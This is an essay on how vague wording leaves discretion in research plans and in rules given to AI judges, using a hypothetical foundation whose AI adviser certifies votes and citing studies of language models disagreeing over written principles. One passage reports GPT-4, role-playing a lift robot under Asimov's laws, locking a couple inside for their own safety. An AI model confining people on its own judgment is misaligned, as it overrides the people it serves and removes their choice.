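A junior researcher was embarrassed to hear herself saying "uhuh" throughout a recorded interview. A senior colleague told her not to worry, because the transcriber would leave the sounds out. Neither of them saw this as a decision about the study, but Van Drimmelen did, because it meant that the interviewer's side of the interaction would not count as data. Readers of the transcript could not tell whether she had encouraged certain answers.

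The researchers talked about keeping logs of their decisions, but the junior ones were often unsure what to enter. One asked, "Which decisions did we make exactly?" The foundation's public log would have the same gap. Suppose the panel's nine members eat lunch together between rounds, and a likeable philosopher among them talks about hens. The log records every exchange with the AI adviser but nothing said at lunch, because nobody thought to ask whether lunch was part of the reflection. The trustees could truthfully say they had logged every departure they knew of. An outsider who observed the panel all day, including at lunch, might notice departures they had missed.

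Van Drimmelen and colleagues did not measure how much such choices affected the findings, and leaving out "uhuh" may have changed nothing. They also studied only one field, which they chose partly because its emotional subject might make discretion easier to see.

### Vague words

In one project, participants had to fill in a questionnaire "before the intervention". As the first session approached, the researchers realized that someone could do this on her phone a few minutes beforehand, which they didn't want. They considered requiring an hour's gap, but decided to send plenty of reminders and hope the problem would not arise. Another project recruited people with a "life-threatening condition". Some heart patients live fairly normally but could die if an operation goes badly, while other patients have at most two years to live and will spend most of that time in hospital. The phrase covered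 both groups, though results from one might not apply to the other.

The foundation's plan depends on what counts as "animal welfare". Vaccinating dogs against rabies is good for dogs, but charities often pay for it because dogs infect people. If the panel's median is 20%, animal welfare gets $8 million a year. A trustee who prefers human health could propose counting a $2 million dog-vaccination grant towards that share. If the foundation would have paid for the vaccines anyway, her proposal would move $2 million from hens to clinics without changing the panel's vote.

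### Cases the plan did not foresee

One research team wrote a new rule to deal with an unforeseen case and immediately had to interpret it. The team needed to know how much medical care its patients had received, but some had died somewhere other than where they joined the study. The researchers agreed to collect the missing information from the second location "if possible". One of them thought this was clear enough. Another answered, "yes, but what does that *mean*?" Telephoning the doctor there would take half an hour per patient, the doctor would need proof of the patient's consent, and the consent forms could be sent only by secure email.

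More detail at the start would not necessarily have helped. Van Drimmelen and colleagues found that precise instructions create new discretion when they turn out to be impossible or unwise to follow. They point out that preparing for every possible misunderstanding of every question soon stops being worth the time, though they don't claim to have shown that the fully specific plan Wicherts and colleagues recommend is unattainable.

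Suppose that after the panel's second round, a large country bans the cages that two of the six arguments for animals describe. The trustees agree that the panel should hear about "major developments". A week later, a charity lowers its estimate of the cost of saving a child's life by 10%. The trustees now have to decide whether that is major when everyone knows which cause the new estimate helps.

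### Reading the result

Even a complete answer may not fit the options on a form. *Navigating Ambiguity and Uncertainty in End-of-Life Care Research Practice* (Van Drimmelen, Slagboom and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about whether patients would approve of a medical professional carrying out a particular intervention. Many said they would approve if the doctors consulted them, but not if the doctors decided alone. The interviewer asked, "Which box do I tick then?" When a similar difficulty came up in the 2024 study, a senior researcher pointed out that people with the same opinion could be recorded as giving opposite answers. The team kept the question and planned to discuss its faults in the report.

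A member of the foundation's panel might think that animals should get 30% if other funders ignore them and 10% if they don't. The script accepts only one number, so she enters 20%, which she thinks is wrong in either case. The trustees then have to turn the panel's median into grants. If it is 18%, they have to spend $7.2 million a year on animals. The arguments that persuaded the panel may all have been about caged hens, but the trustees could give the whole sum to a donkey sanctuary and still comply with the plan.

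### Why another rule does not end the problem

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein raises a difficulty for the idea that more careful definitions will settle everything. He imagines a pupil who has learned to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1,000, he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher objects that he should go on as before, and the pupil replies that he is doing so.

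Everything the pupil wrote earlier fits the rule "add 2 up to 1,000, then add 4", so the earlier examples can't prove him wrong. The teacher could explain what "as before" means, but the pupil could take the explanation in an unexpected way too. A rule for interpreting a rule is also made of words, so it needs interpreting too. If people had to interpret every rule before they could apply it, no rule would settle anything. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show it in how they apply the rule.

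Saul Kripke turned this into a puzzle about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which works like this:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

All her past sums fit both meanings, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 the right answer and not 5. She might say that she told herself to count the two groups together, but he can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Her tendency to answer 125 doesn't make that answer correct, and she also tends to make some mistakes. The sceptic concludes that no fact about her settles what she meant. In the solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, other people can treat her as meaning addition as long as her answers agree with theirs often enough.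 Many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein held this view, since he said the paradox rested on a misunderstanding.

Both arguments show that a formula, examples and further instructions do not by themselves guarantee that people will apply a word in the same way. Neither gives anyone a reason to answer 5 when asked for 68 + 57. Shared training and practice do much to produce agreement. People who have learned arithmetic agree about 68 + 57 and correct anyone who doesn't, and the same is true of the median of nine votes. But the arguments apply to "median" as much as to "animal welfare", so the trustees can't use them to identify which words will cause trouble.

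The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that general words in a law have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of doubt", as *Closing the Loop* (2026) summarizes his account. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank on a war memorial, and a judge has to use discretion in these unclear cases. Hart called this feature of language open texture and thought it partly reflected unsettled aims. Lawmakers who banned vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have asked how much quiet they would give up so that a child could drive an electric toy car. The foundation's panel may likewise never have weighed hens against donkeys. If so, research into what its members meant could not reveal a preference between the two. Van Drimmelen and colleagues found doubts of this kind in research as well, for example about how much to burden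 dying patients to improve care for later ones.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also quotes Hart's remark that rules for interpreting rules can reduce uncertainty but not eliminate it, because they use general terms that need interpreting too. His conclusion is milder than the sceptic's, since it leaves the core of clear cases intact and makes definitions worth writing. If "animal welfare" is defined as "grants whose main purpose is to benefit animals", it includes better housing for hens and excludes dog vaccination meant to protect people. A charity that vaccinates dogs to benefit both the dogs and people remains a hard case.

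### Arvan's trilemma

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that anyone who gives moral principles to a machine must choose among three bad options.

Programmers can define the moral terms strictly. For instance, they might define respect for humanity as never initiating physical force against anyone. But the machine then couldn't drag someone off an unsafe bridge. Adding exceptions doesn't solve this, because people don't agree on which ones to add.

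They can instead leave the machine some freedom to interpret the terms, but it might then find loopholes, as people do when they have that freedom. Arvan imagines a psychopath who watches an enemy drown and tells himself that he didn't kill anyone but only failed to help. The right amount of freedom would rule out such excuses and still allow for emergencies, but people disagree about how much freedom that is.

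Or the machine can learn what moral terms mean by observing human behaviour. It may then learn our failings along with our standards, and its programmers will find it hard to predict what it will learn.

Arvan proposes giving machines the human ability to imagine different pasts and futures, so that they can work out and broadly follow the range of interpretations a moral community has negotiated. That range would stay partly vague and keep changing, which suits a machine living among people better than it suits a plan that nobody may alter.

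His argument shows that no setting will satisfy everyone, though a particular machine might still do well in most cases. Today's language models combine the last two options. They learn the meanings of moral words from enormous amounts of human writing and further training, then apply written principles with much freedom. A foundation that uses one as its adviser therefore takes on both risks.

### What code and a fixed model settle

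Suppose the foundation's script counts a vote only if the AI adviser certifies that the member was informed and not coerced. The code guarantees that a "no" on either point cancels the vote, and fixing the model's version prevents anyone from switching to another version to get the answer they want. But the script doesn't define "informed" or "coerced", so their meaning depends on the model's training.

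During a break, the chair tells the veterinarian that the foundation may not renew its grant to her clinic if the panel "goes too far". Some people would call that coercive and others tactless. A panel member who has read that hens die in slaughterhouses, but doesn't know how, might or might not count as informed. The trustees never discussed how to classify either case, and the model will classify both.

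*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how far the interpretation of a fixed rule can stray from what people expect. GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. The robot had heard that a deadly virus was spreading and that everyone had to stay indoors. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, it applied the first law and locked them in the lift for their own safety. Later it applied the same law and let them out, because keeping them there might now do more harm than good.

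A model may also make a disputed word look settled. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge who tested a claim about common knowledge by asking a model whether a dog would be harmed by more than an hour shut in a car at 98 degrees Fahrenheit. It warns that an answer to such a question can present one view of what a term should cover as fact and leave out the rival readings that the dispute is about. A model also cannot stand in for the public. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found at best a moderate correlation between models' interpretations of legal wording and people's.

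### How often models disagree about written principles

Even when a principle's wording is fixed, different models can apply it differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. The three then judged whether 5,000 responses by OpenAI models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, compared with 35.5% for OpenAI's o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pairs of models agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of responses.

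In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false. Claude judged that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual. Both readings are defensible. Claude was not always the stricter judge. When a user asked how banks assess loans, Claude accepted an educational example, while o3 objected that it lacked a warning about financial advice.

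These rates probably overstate the disagreement in everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues designed their scenarios to make values conflict. But moral reflection deals largely with such conflicts.

He et al. tested shorter principles. Five open-weight models judged real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This happened in over 85% of conversations for two of those rules, one about equality and fair treatment and one about seeking only humanity's benefit. This measure is stricter than pairwise agreement because it counts a single dissenter as disagreement, even though six of the ten possible pairs agree. Some of the disagreement may also come from applying rules to conversations where they are barely relevant.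 For example, a reply about a spreadsheet doesn't recognize anyone's right to equality, which one model may call a violation and another may not.

Part of the disagreement between models may come from each model's own inconsistency rather than from different readings of a principle. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had six models decide which of two chatbot answers a written principle favoured. When two models agreed that the principle applied, they picked the same answer about 73% of the time. But a model that repeated the task agreed with its own earlier choices only 81% of the time. Most of the disagreement between models could therefore be the same inconsistency that a single model shows when it repeats the task. The difference of about eight percentage points between the two rates is better evidence that models read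 the principles differently.

Their result also means that the foundation's verdicts can vary even when its model is fixed. The same model could certify a member as informed on Monday but not on Tuesday. The plan could require the majority answer from, say, 11 runs, which would make the verdict more consistent but no more correct.

Clifford and colleagues found that a list of principles also leaves room for interpretation because it doesn't specify what to do when its principles conflict. They asked a model for one decision based on the whole list, then compared it with a simple majority of the verdicts on each principle. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time. Rewriting the principles raised agreement to 78%.

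Other remedies have also reduced disagreement. He and colleagues told every judge to follow the same interpretive strategy, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, judges given no strategy disagreed the most or nearly the most. How much a strategy helped depended on the rule, as Hart would have expected. Narrow and broad readings can also give opposite verdicts, so whoever chooses the strategy may also determine the verdict. In *UDHRBench* (2026), where models looked for human rights violations, adding worked examples to the instructions raised a measure of agreement between ChatGPT and Gemini from 0.69 to 0.77.

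That measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge gave its usual mix of answers at random. Correcting for chance can make a large difference. In *WHBench* (2026), two models judged answers to questions about women's health. They agreed on equity 91.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.153, which implies that chance alone would produce about 90% agreement. That can happen when both judges give nearly everything the same mark. They agreed on whether an answer had followed instructions only 85.7% of the time, but kappa was 0.641. The judgments were more reliable on this more concrete criterion, even though the raw agreement was lower.

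### Testing the plan before committing to it

The trustees can discover that a word is vague before a dispute arises. Bertran and colleagues suggest giving a published study's specification to many AI analysts and measuring how much their results differ. A wide spread shows that the specification left important choices open and helps identify them. The researchers tried this with one human team's analysis of the soccer data, and the AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's estimate, so the unstated choices mattered little in that case.

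A version for the foundation would work as follows. The trustees write sample cases, including some they expect to be difficult. They give the plan and the cases to ten readers who don't consult each other and have had no part in writing it. Each reader answers yes or no, and the trustees count how many pairs of readers agree. If k of n readers say yes, the share of pairs that agree is:

[k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

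Ten readers form 45 pairs. If they split 7 to 3, the seven form 21 agreeing pairs and the three form another 3, so 24 of the 45 pairs agree, or 53%. That is close to the minimum, because even a 5–5 split gives 44%. Invented results for four cases might look like this:

| Does this grant count as animal welfare? | Yes | No | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better housing for hens | 10 | 0 | 100% |
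| Finding replacements for animals in medical research | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| Vaccinating dogs against rabies | 7 | 3 | 53% |
| Treating donkeys that poor families depend on | 5 | 5 | 44% |

The average is 69%, but the trustees could raise it to 91% by adding ten cases as easy as the hens. Arvan makes a similar complaint about GenEth, a program that matched ethicists' answers 88% of the time on questions such as what to do about a bale of hay in the road. He adds that a rate of agreement doesn't measure how serious the disagreements are. The trustees should therefore look at each case separately and focus on those that would move the most money.

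When the readers disagree about what a word means, the trustees can choose one reading, write it into the plan and test the new wording on new readers. They should do this before the panel votes, though even then a trustee will often be able to tell which reading helps her cause. Clifford and colleagues similarly recommend flagging unstable cases for people to examine before anyone trains a model on them.

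Language models make the test easy to run, but they may all misread the rules in the same way. *Lumen-bench* (2026) reports that three models from different companies gave identical labels to 91.1% of 607 responses, and warns that this does not rule out correlated errors. Ten models trained on similar text might agree that "welfare" means freedom from pain, when half the trustees think it also includes a natural life. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their analysts may share blind spots too. The trustees should include human readers in the test, some from each side of the dispute, and check whether the models agree with them as well as with each other.

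The test also can't reveal a disagreement about a case that nobody thought to include, so it would have missed the question of lunch. Its readers also have nothing at stake. Ten strangers may all agree that a donkey sanctuary is within the rules, or that a remark by the chair wasn't coercion, but a trustee who has just lost a vote will look much harder for another reading.

For the disputes that remain, the plan could name an interpreter who publishes her reasons and has to follow her own earlier rulings. Courts do this with precedent, as He and colleagues note. If she rules that vaccinating dogs counts as animal welfare because dogs benefit, the $2 million comes out of the hens' share. The next year, a trustee who favours animals might ask her to rule that a clinic's campaign to vaccinate cattle qualifies, for the same reason, for money the panel set aside for animals. She would have to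 agree or explain what makes cattle different.
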